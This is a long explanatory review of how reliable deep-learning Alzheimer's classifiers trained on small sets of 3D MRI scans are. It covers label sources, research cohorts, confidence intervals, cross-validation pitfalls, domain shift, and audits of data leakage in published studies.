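# Reliability of Deep-Learning Alzheimer's Classifiers Trained on Small Sets of 3D MRI Scans

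## Brain scans, diagnoses and the cohorts that supply the training data

Deep-learning classifiers for Alzheimer's disease are neural networks that take a three-dimensional magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) head scan and return a diagnostic label, usually Alzheimer's dementia, mild cognitive impairment or healthy. Researchers train them on scans of volunteers whom clinicians have already diagnosed. Most volunteers come from a handful of research cohorts, and a typical study has a few hundred people with the disease. How reliable a classifier is on new patients depends on what the disease does to the brain, how the training scans were labeled, and who volunteered.

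### The disease and what a scan shows of it

Alzheimer's disease (AD) is the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory, language, judgment and other mental abilities. AD is progressive and irreversible, and it leaves plaques of the protein amyloid-beta outside the brain's nerve cells and tangles of the protein tau inside them. For a diagnosis of dementia from any cause, *The diagnosis of dementia due to Alzheimer's disease* (McKhann, Knopman and colleagues, 2011) requires a decline in at least two mental domains that interferes with work or usual activities. A person whose decline shows up on testing but who still manages daily life has mild cognitive impairment (MCI). McKhann and colleagues describe the distinction between MCI and dementia as inherently a clinical judgment, based on what the patient and someone close to the patient report about daily affairs. Some people with MCI develop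 AD dementia, some develop another dementia, and others remain stable for years.

The standard structural scan uses T1 weighting, which shows brain tissue in shades of grey and the fluid in and around it as dark. When nerve cells die, the tissue shrinks (atrophy) and the dark spaces widen. In AD, the loss is heaviest in the temporal lobes and on the inner surface of the parietal lobes. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that supports memory, shrinks early, and the fluid-filled ventricles enlarge.

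This pattern does not prove AD. In *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease*, Jack, Andrews and colleagues (2024) list anatomical MRI among the markers of processes that AD shares with other brain diseases. They describe an 89-year-old man who had been diagnosed with probable AD several years earlier. Both his hippocampi had shrunk markedly and his amyloid scan was abnormal, but his tau scan was too close to normal to explain the atrophy. Jack and colleagues concluded that he probably had a second disease as well, LATE (limbic-predominant age-related TDP-43 encephalopathy), in which a different protein damages the same region.

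Atrophy also comes late. Amyloid usually builds up first, then tau spreads, and atrophy and symptoms follow, though the order varies from person to person. An MRI scan may look normal in the early stages, according to *Alzheimer's Disease* (Radiological Society of North America and American College of Radiology, 2026). A classifier that relied only on atrophy would therefore misclassify some other diseases as AD and miss people whose brains have not yet shrunk, even if it measured atrophy perfectly.

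### Where the labels come from

Researchers can label a scan in three ways. A clinician can diagnose the person from their medical history, an examination and cognitive tests. A laboratory can measure biomarkers, either by positron emission tomography (PET) with a tracer that binds to amyloid or tau, or by testing proteins in spinal fluid or blood. After death, a pathologist can grade the plaques and tangles under a microscope. Most published models learn from clinical diagnoses because these are easier to get, according to *Deep learning for risk-based stratification of cognitively impaired individuals*. That study's external test cohort included fewer than 50 people with autopsy gradings.

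Autopsies show that the clinical label is sometimes wrong. Trudel, Therriault and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia are more specific*, compared the last clinical diagnosis with the autopsy in 6,363 people with dementia from research centres across the United States. Of those diagnosed with probable AD dementia, 58% to 80% had AD pathology, depending on how much pathology the definition required. When it required intermediate or high pathology, 20.2% did not meet it. Misdiagnosis was more common when symptoms had begun late in life (23.8%) than early (6.9%). Nearly all the misdiagnosed people with late onset had vascular damage, and 31% had LATE.

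Clinical diagnosis is weakest at the mildest stage of dementia, when a scan would be most useful. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* sorts diagnoses by the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), which runs from 0 (no dementia) through 0.5 (very mild) to 3 (severe). Among people whose autopsies later showed AD without Lewy body disease, another common cause of dementia, clinicians had recognised AD in 57% of those rated 0.5 and 86% of those rated 1.

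Biomarker results and a clinician's diagnosis can also differ without either being wrong, because biomarkers measure biological changes while clinicians assess symptoms. Jack and colleagues define AD by its biology, so an abnormal amyloid PET scan or fluid test of proven accuracy is enough for the diagnosis, with or without symptoms. The International Working Group, another expert panel, requires symptoms as well. It regards a healthy person with abnormal biomarkers as merely at risk, as *From clinical judgment to biology* explains. A volunteer with plaques and a good memory therefore has AD under the first set of criteria but not the second, and is labeled cognitively normal (CN) in most training sets.

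All of these labels take considerable time and effort to obtain. A clinical diagnosis requires a specialist's time, an interview with an informant and often formal neuropsychological testing. Determining which people with MCI progress takes years of follow-up after the scan. Autopsy labels take the longest. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), the cohort this field relies on most, had secured only 94 brain donations by the end of 2018, 14 years after its launch (Perrin, Franklin and colleagues, 2024, *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Neuropathology Core*).

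### Four cohorts

Besides ADNI, three sources appear often in the literature: the Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL), the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) and the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC). The ADNI figures below are the sums of the enrolments that Perrin and colleagues give for each phase. Those for AIBL and OASIS come from *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026).

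| Cohort | Size | Who is in it | Who or what decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 2,423 enrolled from 2004 to 2021: 411 AD dementia, 1,115 MCI, 897 controls | Research volunteers at dozens of sites; the first phase favoured people with symptoms | A physician, after a series of clinical tests |
| AIBL | 1,112: 211 AD, 133 MCI, 768 CN | Australian volunteers, under entry rules similar to ADNI's | A physician, after a series of clinical tests |
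| OASIS | 1,098: 489 AD, 609 CN | Adults, including some controls younger than 55 | The CDR alone; any rating above 0 counts as AD |
| NACC | Still growing; 6,363 people with dementia and an autopsy in the study by Trudel and colleagues | Patients and volunteers at US Alzheimer's research centres | A clinician or a panel at each centre |

Over seventeen years, ADNI enrolled 411 people with AD dementia, and studies often use fewer. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) reviewed the field, then built and compared the main kinds of network. They kept 336 people with AD and 330 CN participants after excluding anyone in those groups whose diagnosis changed over time. This exclusion makes the labels cleaner than a memory clinic could offer. The 336 people with AD contributed 1,106 scanning sessions because ADNI invites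 its volunteers back, so the number of images overstates the number of people.

NACC is a data hub for many centres, and its rules are looser. According to *Characteristics of patients misdiagnosed with Alzheimer’s disease and their medication use*, its participants come through neurologists' referrals and community outreach and return for annual visits, and either a consensus panel or a single physician makes the diagnosis, depending on the centre. NACC and ADNI share some participants. In 2021 a repository that matched DNA profiles found 49 ADNI volunteers with autopsy records in NACC, and ADNI's pathologists had not known about them. A developer who trains on ADNI and tests on NACC therefore cannot assume that the two groups contain different people.

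### From scan to prediction

A raw scan is a block of brightness values, one for each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. Software has to make scans from different people comparable before a network can use them. Wen and colleagues tried a minimal and an extensive version of this preparation. Both begin by correcting the gradual drift in brightness that an uneven magnetic field causes. Registration then lines the head up with a template, so that a given voxel falls on roughly the same anatomy in everyone. The minimal version moves and stretches the head as a whole (linear registration). The extensive version also warps it locally (non-linear registration) and removes the skull and scalp, a step that can introduce errors. Both can end with intensity rescaling, which maps brightness onto a common range, because MRI brightness has no fixed unit and the same tissue can have different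 values in two scans.

Rescaling turned out to matter far more than the rest. Without it, a whole-brain network scored 0.50 on people held back from training, no better than a coin toss; with it, the network scored 0.80. The choice between minimal and extensive preparation moved the score only from 0.85 to 0.86. (These are balanced accuracies, a measure defined below.)

The prepared scan, about 6.3 million voxels in the minimal version, goes into a convolutional neural network (CNN). The first layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Pooling layers shrink the result so later filters cover larger structures. Fully connected layers at the end combine everything into one value per diagnosis, and a last step rescales these values so they add up to one. The rescaled values look like probabilities but may not match how often the diagnosis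 is correct. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs agree with the labels.

Designs differ mainly in how much of the brain the network receives at once:

- A whole-brain network takes the entire volume and keeps all the spatial information. It gets only one training example per scan, however, and it has a great many weights to set. In the version that Wen and colleagues built, the first fully connected layer alone has about 42 million.
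- A patch-based design cuts the volume into cubes. Their best version used 36 cubes, 50 mm on a side, trained a separate network on each and let the networks vote, with the weakest left out.
- A region-based design keeps only the part that experts expect to matter, here one cube around each hippocampus. Fewer inputs leave less room for the network to memorise accidents of the training set, at the price of ignoring damage elsewhere.
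- A two-dimensional design works on slices. Each scan gave 129 of them, and the team could start from ResNet-18, a network already trained on everyday photographs. But each slice arrives without its neighbours, and 129 slices of one head are still one person.

For telling AD from CN, the best hippocampal network reached 0.88, the whole-brain network 0.86, the 36 voting networks 0.83 and the slice network 0.79. Wen and colleagues also applied a linear support vector machine, a much older and simpler method, to maps of grey-matter density, and it too reached 0.88. They used the same held-back people to choose among network designs and to score them, so the network figures are somewhat inflated. Even so, there is little sign in them that depth or three-dimensional context helps much at this sample size.

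### What the networks have to tell apart

AD against CN is the most common task, attempted in 25 of the 32 CNN studies in the same review. Nine studies tried MCI against CN. Seven tried to separate stable from progressive MCI, which means predicting who will develop AD dementia within a set period, usually three years. Akhavan Aghdam, Bozdag and Saeed (2025) also use a three-year limit in *Machine-learning models for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data*.

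AD against CN is the easiest of these tasks and the least useful in a clinic, because it compares the two ends of the range. In the ADNI sample, people with AD averaged 23.2 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short questionnaire, and CN people averaged 29.1. Doctors seldom need a scan to tell such groups apart. Patients who are hard to diagnose, such as those with a different dementia or with two diseases at once, have no class in this task.

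Distinguishing MCI from CN is harder because the decline is slight and the MCI group mixes people who are developing AD with people who have something else. Distinguishing stable from progressive MCI is the task where a scan might give a doctor new information. At the start, the two groups averaged 28.0 and 26.9 on the questionnaire, too close for the score to be much use in classifying an individual. The networks also did worse on this task, with the hippocampal design falling from 0.88 to 0.78 and the whole-brain design from about 0.85 to 0.73.

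### Measuring accuracy

Perrin and colleagues tabulate the first 100 autopsies in ADNI. These cases can serve as a worked example, with the clinician's diagnosis treated as the classifier's prediction and the autopsy finding as the true label.

| | AD pathology at autopsy | Little or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician diagnosed AD | 72 | 19 | 91 |
| Clinician did not | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

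Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test catches, here 72 of 76, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 5 of 24, or 21%. The clinicians' plain accuracy is 77%, only one percentage point higher than if they had diagnosed AD in everybody. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for the unequal sizes of the two groups. It is 0.58 for the clinicians and 0.50 for diagnosing everybody.

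Perrin and colleagues report a specificity of 79%, but that figure is actually the positive predictive value, the share of AD diagnoses that autopsy confirmed (72 of 91). The true specificity is low largely because almost everyone in the series had some cognitive impairment, so the clinicians saw few people who were easy to rule out. Specificity can be much higher with a different comparison group. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases* reports a specificity of at least 89.5% for each of nine brain diseases among 455 German autopsy cases.

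A network gives each scan a score, and scores above a chosen cut-off count as AD. Raising the cut-off increases specificity but reduces sensitivity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Suppose two patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.1. The patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75; chance would give 0.50. Because the AUC does not depend on a particular cut-off, a network may rank patients above healthy people well at a new hospital and still misclassify many of them if it uses its original cut-off.

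### When training and use differ

All of these figures come from particular people scanned on particular scanners. Domain shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later used on. Huang and colleagues distinguish three kinds, writing X for the scan and Y for the diagnosis.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the images, P(X), caused by new scanners or scanning protocols. It can cause problems before a network is used. When Wen and colleagues checked the quality of their prepared scans, they had to discard 39 of the 193 from OASIS, but only 30 of more than 6,000 from ADNI.

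*Label shift* is a change in the mix of diagnoses, P(Y). In the data that Wen and colleagues used, AD patients made up half of the AD and CN participants in ADNI but only 15% in AIBL. If a classifier had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% in both cohorts, 85% of the people it flagged in ADNI would have AD. In AIBL only half would, because healthy people outnumber patients so heavily that false positives are as common as true positives. Balanced accuracy would be 0.85 in both cohorts and so would not show this difference.

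*Concept shift* is a change in how a given scan is labelled, P(Y|X). OASIS has no MCI category, and 56 of the 78 people it supplied as AD cases had a CDR of only 0.5. In ADNI, 785 of the 787 people with MCI have that rating, as do 160 of the 336 people with AD. Most people with a rating of 0.5 would therefore count as MCI in ADNI, while all of them count as AD in OASIS. A network trained on ADNI can classify such a person correctly by ADNI's criteria and still be wrong by those of OASIS. For this reason, Wen and colleagues did not expect their networks to do well on OASIS, even before testing them. OASIS also acquires its images differently from ADNI, so a developer cannot tell from a low OASIS score alone whether the difference in imaging or in diagnostic definitions caused it.

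## What a small sample can and cannot establish

Even when a classifier is used on scans like those it was trained on, it can fail because it learned from too few people, and a study can miss the failure because it tested on too few. One scan contains far more values than a study has participants. *Generalizable deep learning model for early Alzheimer’s disease detection from structural MRIs* (Liu, Masurkar and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-dimensional CNN trained on ADNI scans from 463 people. Each scan had 121 × 145 × 121 voxels, or about 2.1 million values.

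Because each scan has far more voxels than the training set has people, a model can reproduce the training labels without learning anything about the disease. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each voxel by a weight and adds up the results. Some set of weights will almost always classify every training scan correctly, even if the diagnoses are shuffled at random. A large CNN can do the same. This is called overfitting. The model fits chance features of the training set, such as an unusual skull shape or a patch of noise, that do not recur in other people with the disease. High accuracy on the training scans is therefore no evidence that a classifier works.

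In *Deep learning-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Turrisi, Verri and Barla (2024) tried to limit overfitting by shrinking their scans to 96 × 96 × 73 voxels, penalising large weights and using fewer filters per layer. In a two-layer network, cutting the filters to a quarter reduces the number of weights from 56,256 to 3,696. They also added zoomed, shifted and rotated copies of the training scans (data augmentation). These copies train a network to ignore the position of the head, but they don't increase the number of people in the sample.

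Repeat scans of the same person also add little information, in training or in testing, because they share the same anatomy, usually the same diagnosis and often the same scanner. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the training set had 1,939 scans from 463 people, about four each, and the ADNI test set had 297 scans from 90 people. If a network that is right about one scan of a person is nearly always right about the others (a correlation of 0.9, say), those 297 test scans carry about as much information as 97 scans of 97 different people.

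### Too few people to learn from

A learning curve plots performance on people held back from training against the size of the training set. Liu and colleagues drew one by training their CNN on random subsets of the ADNI training data. They did the same with a conventional model that used 138 measurements of the volume and thickness of brain regions. The conventional model improved when its share of the data rose from 50% to 70%, but hardly changed after that. The CNN was still improving when it had data from all 463 people, so that was too few for it to reach its best performance. The curve cannot show how many would have been enough.

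Simple models need less training data. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) reports that linear support vector machines gained nothing from larger training sets in brain-imaging studies of depression. However, the size of the test set strongly affected how far the reported accuracy was from the true accuracy. A promising model is therefore worth keeping even if its training set was small, but it should be tested on a large set.

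### Too few people to test on

Suppose a test set contains 15 people with AD and a network detects 13 of them. Its sensitivity in this sample is 87%. Another 15 patients would probably have given a different count, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If many teams repeated the study and each computed a 95% interval by a sound method, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, keeps every candidate value p that satisfies

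|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the observed proportion and n the number of patients. In words, it keeps the true values that would make the observed result unsurprising. For 13 of 15, they run from 62% to 96%. The network may miss more than a third of patients, or only one in 25.

If the network detects 130 of 150 patients, the sensitivity is again 87%, but the interval runs from 80% to 91%. With ten times as many patients, the interval is about a third as wide, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

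Here, n includes only people with the disease. Adding a thousand healthy volunteers would make the specificity estimate precise but leave the sensitivity as uncertain as before. With 15 patients, the uncertainty in sensitivity alone gives the balanced accuracy a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points either way.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how confidence intervals behave in practice. It simulated thousands of test sets of different sizes from the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks, such as reading chest X-rays and photographs of skin. With only ten cases, Wilson's interval for accuracy contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The bootstrap interval, which is found by resampling the test cases to see how much the score varies, did so 88% to 91% of the time. But intervals from ten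 cases were typically about 0.5 wide, which makes them nearly useless even when they are reliable. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 took about 250 cases. A width of 0.05 took about 1,000 cases for balanced accuracy and more than 1,000 for the AUC. The intervals failed most often when the classes were unequal in size, as they usually are in Alzheimer's test sets.

Liu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.876 for telling CN people from the rest in their ADNI test set, with a 95% interval of 0.871 to 0.881. Given the figures above, an interval 0.01 wide is not plausible for 90 people. They used 100 bootstrap resamples, and the width is about what would result from dividing the spread of the resampled scores by the square root of 100. That calculation would give the uncertainty of the resamples' average, which shrinks toward zero as more resamples are taken.

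### Why the spread across folds is not a confidence interval

Researchers with few participants are reluctant to set many aside for testing, so they often use cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the participants into five groups (folds), train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. They then report the average of the five scores. The variation among those scores is not a reliable error bar for the average.

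The usual formula for such an error bar assumes independent scores, but these are not independent because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their people. Some teams also repeat the procedure with new random folds, which produces more scores from the same participants. Because the formula divides by the square root of the number of scores, each repeat shortens the error bar even though the real uncertainty remains.

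Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the difference with simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. He set the difficulty so that a linear classifier would be about 75% accurate, estimated the accuracy by cross-validation, and then measured it on 10,000 new cases. He repeated this 1,000 times for two kinds of cross-validation: leaving out one case at a time, and making 50 random splits with 20% of the cases left out. The table compares the error bar computed from the folds with the actual error, which is the margin that contained 90% of the cross-validated estimates, with 5% too high and 5% too low.

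| Cases | Leave one out: from folds | Leave one out: actual | 50 splits: from folds | 50 splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8% | ±18.9% | ±3.4% | ±15.3% |
| 100 | ±7.4% | ±10.3% | ±2.0% | ±8.1% |
| 300 | ±4.1% | ±5.9% | ±1.1% | ±4.1% |
| 1,000 | ±2.2% | ±2.9% | ±0.6% | ±2.1% |

Random splits gave slightly better estimates of accuracy, but their error bars were only about a quarter of the correct length. Varoquaux then replaced the trained classifier with the best possible decision rule, which needed no training, and the errors were about the same. The errors therefore came from having too few cases to measure accuracy precisely, not from unstable training. Neither a better network nor a better form of cross-validation can fix that.

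Errors on real brain-imaging data were about ten points either way, similar to those in the simulation with 100 cases. *Validating the Validation* (2019) reanalyzed models that predict the biological activity of chemicals. It adapted the simulation to the AUC and also found that error bars from cross-validation were often too narrow.

### Choosing the best of many models

A small test set is more misleading when a team also uses it to choose a model. Suppose the team tests 20 networks on the same 50 people, and each network has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 90% on average by luck, ten points above its true accuracy. With 500 people, the best would score about 83%. Networks trained on the same scans tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. To avoid it, the team can choose a network using one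 group of people and test only that network on another.

Varoquaux demonstrated the effect on brain recordings from a volunteer looking at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the labels in every second session, so no method should have scored above 50%. Then he tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, smoothing and feature selection. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the best combination reached 57%, and with four it reached 71%. A researcher who had only four sessions and published the best result would have reported a clear finding that was due to chance.

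Turrisi and colleagues trained 15 versions of a 3D CNN on 550 people from ADNI, combining five network depths with three forms of augmentation. Accuracy varied by up to 10%. At an accuracy near 80%, chance alone would spread 15 independent scores from a sample this size over about six points, so at least some of the difference is probably real. They had first tried a single split with 10% of the people in the test set, but switched to seven-fold cross-validation because the results varied too much. The 11 earlier Alzheimer's studies they reviewed had a median sample of 433. A 10% test set from a sample of that size would have only about 43 people, including both patients and controls.

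Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined the classification and segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat the existing ones. Among the classification papers, the typical margin was one percentage point of accuracy, the typical test set had 500 images, and 13% included a significance test. Christodoulou and colleagues used the margin and the size of the test set to estimate the probability that the winning method was in fact no better than the runner-up. That probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. Supporting a one-point margin would require a test set at least eight times larger than the typical one. The estimates depend on how often two models are right about the same images. The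 papers seldom report this, so the researchers used typical values from other data, and the conclusion held when they varied those values.

Selection also happens between studies, because impressive results are easier to publish. Varoquaux combined several reviews of brain-imaging research, including studies of AD, and found that reported accuracy usually fell as samples grew, the opposite of what learning curves would predict. Larger cohorts may include more varied patients and scanners, which would make the task harder. But *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* points out that chance variation in small test sets alone can inflate results, even if the patients in them are no more alike than those in larger sets.

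### A small study with a matching external result

In *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI*, Li, Ung and Correia (2026) studied how much a network can learn from a small public cohort. They used 214 people from OASIS-1, of whom 124 had a CDR of 0, 65 had a CDR of 0.5, and 25 had a CDR of 1 or more and were counted as AD. Each person contributed seven horizontal slices from the middle of the brain. Li and colleagues trained one network entirely on these slices. For a second, they took MobileNetV2, which had already been trained on everyday photographs, and trained only a small final part. They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times, keeping all of a person's slices in the same fold and averaging the seven predictions.

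The network trained from scratch had an AUC of 0.58 for AD against CN, and the pretrained one had 0.745. A small 3D CNN given the whole brain at reduced resolution scored 0.525, which is about chance. Each round had only about 16 people with AD to train on, because the team had set others aside for testing and for deciding when to stop training.

The study also contains an example of selection on the test set. In an earlier analysis, Li and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same people they then scored, and MCI against AD looked like the easiest task. When they used the AUC, which needs no cut-off, the network trained from scratch scored 0.41 on that task and the pretrained network scored 0.60, the lowest of its four results.

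Li and colleagues report an AUC of 0.745 with a 95% interval of 0.730 to 0.763, but that interval reflects only the variation across ten repeats on the same 149 people. A standard formula for the AUC, published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982, gives a wider interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.86 for 25 patients and 124 controls.

The team then applied the models unchanged to the second release, OASIS-2. In what Li and colleagues call the key result, the pretrained network had an AUC of 0.748 on 13 people with AD and 85 CN people, almost exactly the internal figure. But the interval runs from 0.628 to 0.872, so the network may have performed much worse or much better on the new group. If its true AUC there were 0.65, a result of 0.748 or higher would still occur about one time in eight. Other results in the study changed a lot between releases. On MCI against AD, the AUC of the network trained from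 scratch went from 0.41 in OASIS-1 to 0.72 in OASIS-2.

A more serious problem is that the two groups are not independent. *Open Access Series of Imaging Studies* (Marcus, Fotenos and colleagues, 2010), which introduced OASIS-2, reports that many OASIS-2 participants were also in OASIS-1 and received new random identifiers. Comparing identifiers would therefore not reveal the overlap, and Li and colleagues describe no step to remove it. They acknowledge that the two releases have a common origin and recommend testing on ADNI or AIBL. *The Knight Alzheimer Research Imaging (KARI) dataset* likewise describes the OASIS releases as subsets of one collection at Washington University.

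The scanner did not change either, although Li and colleagues say it did. Marcus and colleagues used a 1.5-tesla Siemens Vision for all of OASIS-2, and *Knowledge-Guided Robust MRI Brain Extraction for Diverse Large-Scale Neuroimaging Studies* lists the same model and sequence settings for OASIS-1. The overlap in participants may explain why the network trained from scratch did better on all four tasks in OASIS-2 than in its own cross-validation, since it could have memorised some of them. The match between 0.745 and 0.748 is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would work on people it has not seen, and no evidence about how it would perform on a different scanner.

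### What a larger sample from the same cohort leaves open

More participants would have narrowed all these intervals, but a confidence interval only describes how results would vary across test sets drawn from the same population. Testing a network on ten thousand more volunteers, recruited under ADNI's rules and scanned to ADNI's protocol, would estimate its accuracy on such volunteers to within about one percentage point. It would not show how accurate the network is at a hospital with different scanners, patients and diagnostic practices.

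Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (2026), in *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*, used larger samples than most, with 1,237 people from ADNI and 662 from OASIS-3. They used random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict how fast each person's scores on the CDR and the Mini-Mental State Examination would worsen, based on MRI measurements and clinical and demographic data. The models explained 33% to 42% of the variation between people within each cohort, but only 18% to 35% when trained on one cohort and tested on the other. Differences in how fast the two groups declined did not account for the drop.

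## Data leakage: audits of published studies and experiments that reproduce it

Data leakage inflates a model's score by letting test data influence how the model is trained or chosen. Testing more people makes an accuracy figure more precise, but the figure can be just as misleading if the larger sample is handled in the same way. Wen and colleagues define leakage as the use of test data in any part of the training process. They looked for it in published Alzheimer's studies, then introduced it into one of their own experiments to measure how much it would change the score.

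### Four routes from the test set into training

A *wrong split* divides images, rather than people, between training and testing. If each scan yields 129 slices and a program randomly assigns four fifths of them to training, about 103 slices of each brain train the network and the other 26 test it. Patches cut from one scan and scans from repeat visits can cause the same problem. Wen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bäckström and colleagues, who trained a 3D network on repeat scans and split the data both ways. Splitting by image raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, to about 99%.

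In a *late split*, the developer splits the data by person, or means to, but only after data augmentation, feature selection or pretraining has already used the whole dataset. If the developer augments the data with rotated copies of every scan before splitting, a scan can land in the training set and its copy in the test set. A developer who selects the brain regions that best separate AD from CN in the full sample has used the test participants' diagnoses. The developer may also pretrain an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild scans, on the whole dataset. Wen and colleagues expect this last mistake to do less damage than a wrong split.

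Biased transfer learning occurs when the data used to pretrain a network include participants from the later test set. For example, a developer trains a network to distinguish AD from CN, then uses its weights as the starting point for MCI against CN. Even if the second task's training and test sets share no participants, a healthy volunteer in its test set may have been in the first task's training set. In that case, the network has already learned to classify that person as healthy. Test participants can also be among the unlabelled scans that some teams use for pretraining.

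*No independent test set.* The developer tunes the network and reports its accuracy on the same participants. For example, a team might test a 3D network on the test participants after every pass through the training data and publish the highest score. This biases the reported accuracy upward in the same way as choosing the best of many networks on one test set.

All four types of leakage can affect 3D networks. Only one form of the wrong split, which puts slices from the same scan in both the training and test sets, is specific to 2D designs. A whole-brain network can have an equivalent problem if scans from one person's repeat visits are divided between the two sets.

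### An audit of 32 studies

Wen and colleagues checked for leakage in the 32 CNN studies they had reviewed, all published up to January 2019. They rated leakage as clear if the paper showed it, unclear if the paper explained too little to rule it out, and otherwise as not detected. Six studies had clear leakage and ten were unclear, so as many as half of the 32 may have had a faulty evaluation. The count excludes Bäckström and colleagues, who caused leakage on purpose to study it.

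The estimate of half could be too low because the audit left out one common practice, choosing the network's design through repeated trials on the test set. The audit excluded it because most papers do not describe how they arrived at their design.

| Input to the network | Studies | Clear or possible leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 2D slices | 11 | 8 |
| Whole 3D scan | 11 | 5 |
| Region around the hippocampus | 4 | 2 |
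| 3D patches | 6 | 1 |

The count treats as 2D one study that Wen and colleagues list as 3D in their summary table but discuss with the slice networks in their text. Problems are most common in the slice-network studies, but nearly half of the whole-scan studies also have a clear or possible problem. Wen and colleagues found or suspected the lack of an independent test set in nine studies, a wrong split in eight, a late split in six and biased transfer learning in one. Eight studies had two of these problems.

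For AD against CN, no study without detected leakage reported a score above 0.91, while six of the flagged studies reported 0.96 or more, including one that reported 1.00. The studies used different participants and methods, so this comparison alone cannot prove that leakage produced the high scores. Results for a 3D network by Hosseini-Asl and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. Its reported accuracy was 0.99, and the audit rated its data split as unclear. Researchers in two other studies ran the code that the network's developers had put online and obtained 0.82 both times.

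Source code has since clarified another unclear case, a 2017 study by Hon and Khan that reported 96.25% accuracy for AD against healthy controls. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, examined the code, which supported their suspicion that the study had split its data by slice. In the wider literature, they found nine Alzheimer's studies with clear leakage, all using 2D networks, with reported accuracies from 90% to 99.9%.

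### Splitting by slice on purpose

To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues trained their slice network, the pretrained ResNet-18, in two ways. In cross-validation, one version kept all of a person's slices together, while the other allowed them to be split between the training and validation sets. They then tested both versions on 200 people from ADNI, set aside at the start, and on the AIBL participants. Neither version had been trained on scans from these people. The scores are balanced accuracies for AD against CN.

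| Split during cross-validation | Cross-validation | New people, ADNI | New people, AIBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| By person | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| By slice | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Splitting by slice gave a perfect score in all five folds, but on new people the network performed about as well as the one developed properly. Its small advantage on AIBL may be chance, since AIBL had only 76 people with AD. Leakage inflated the developers' estimate of accuracy by 20 to 25 points without making the classifier itself worse. Nothing in the cross-validation results would have revealed the error, and a reader could easily mistake the exact agreement between folds for a sign of reliability.

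When slices are split at random, the held-out images contain very little that is new. With four fifths of the slices in the training set, about 96% of the held-out slices have at least one immediate neighbour there, a millimetre away in the same brain.

Yagis and colleagues ran a broader version of the experiment. They took the eight most informative slices from each scan, measured by the variety of grey levels, and gave them to three networks pretrained on photographs: VGG16 with only its final layers retrained, VGG16 with all layers retrained, and ResNet-18. VGG16 is an older and larger design than ResNet-18. They tuned and tested the networks with nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop picks the settings and an outer loop measures accuracy on data the inner loop has not used. This prevents leakage by the fourth route, so only the split differed between the two conditions.

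They used 200 people from ADNI and 200 from OASIS-1, and half of each group were patients. The OASIS scans were the ones Hon and Khan had used. To imitate a small clinical study, they also drew ten random samples of 34 people from the OASIS group. They included two sets of people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease and matched controls, one with 200 people and one with 34. Each cell below gives the accuracy per slice when they split the data by person, followed by the accuracy when they split it by slice.

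| Data | VGG16, final layers | VGG16, all layers | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, 200 people | 70.1% / 95.3% | 66.5% / 95.2% | 68.7% / 96.9% |
| OASIS-1, 200 people | 66.0% / 94.2% | 66.1% / 97.0% | 68.9% / 99.0% |
| OASIS-1, 34 people | 54.4% / 99.2% | 54.3% / 99.3% | 57.5% / 99.0% |
| OASIS-1, 200 people, random labels | 53.4% / 95.9% | 49.3% / 94.8% | 50.8% / 93.7% |
| Parkinson's disease, 200 people | 48.2% / 94.0% | 46.9% / 94.4% | 48.1% / 96.1% |
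| Parkinson's disease, 34 people | 53.9% / 96.0% | 43.0% / 97.8% | 51.4% / 92.6% |

When the scans that Hon and Khan had used were split by slice, VGG16 with all its layers retrained scored 97%, close to their published 96.25%. Its score fell to 66% when the scans were split by person.

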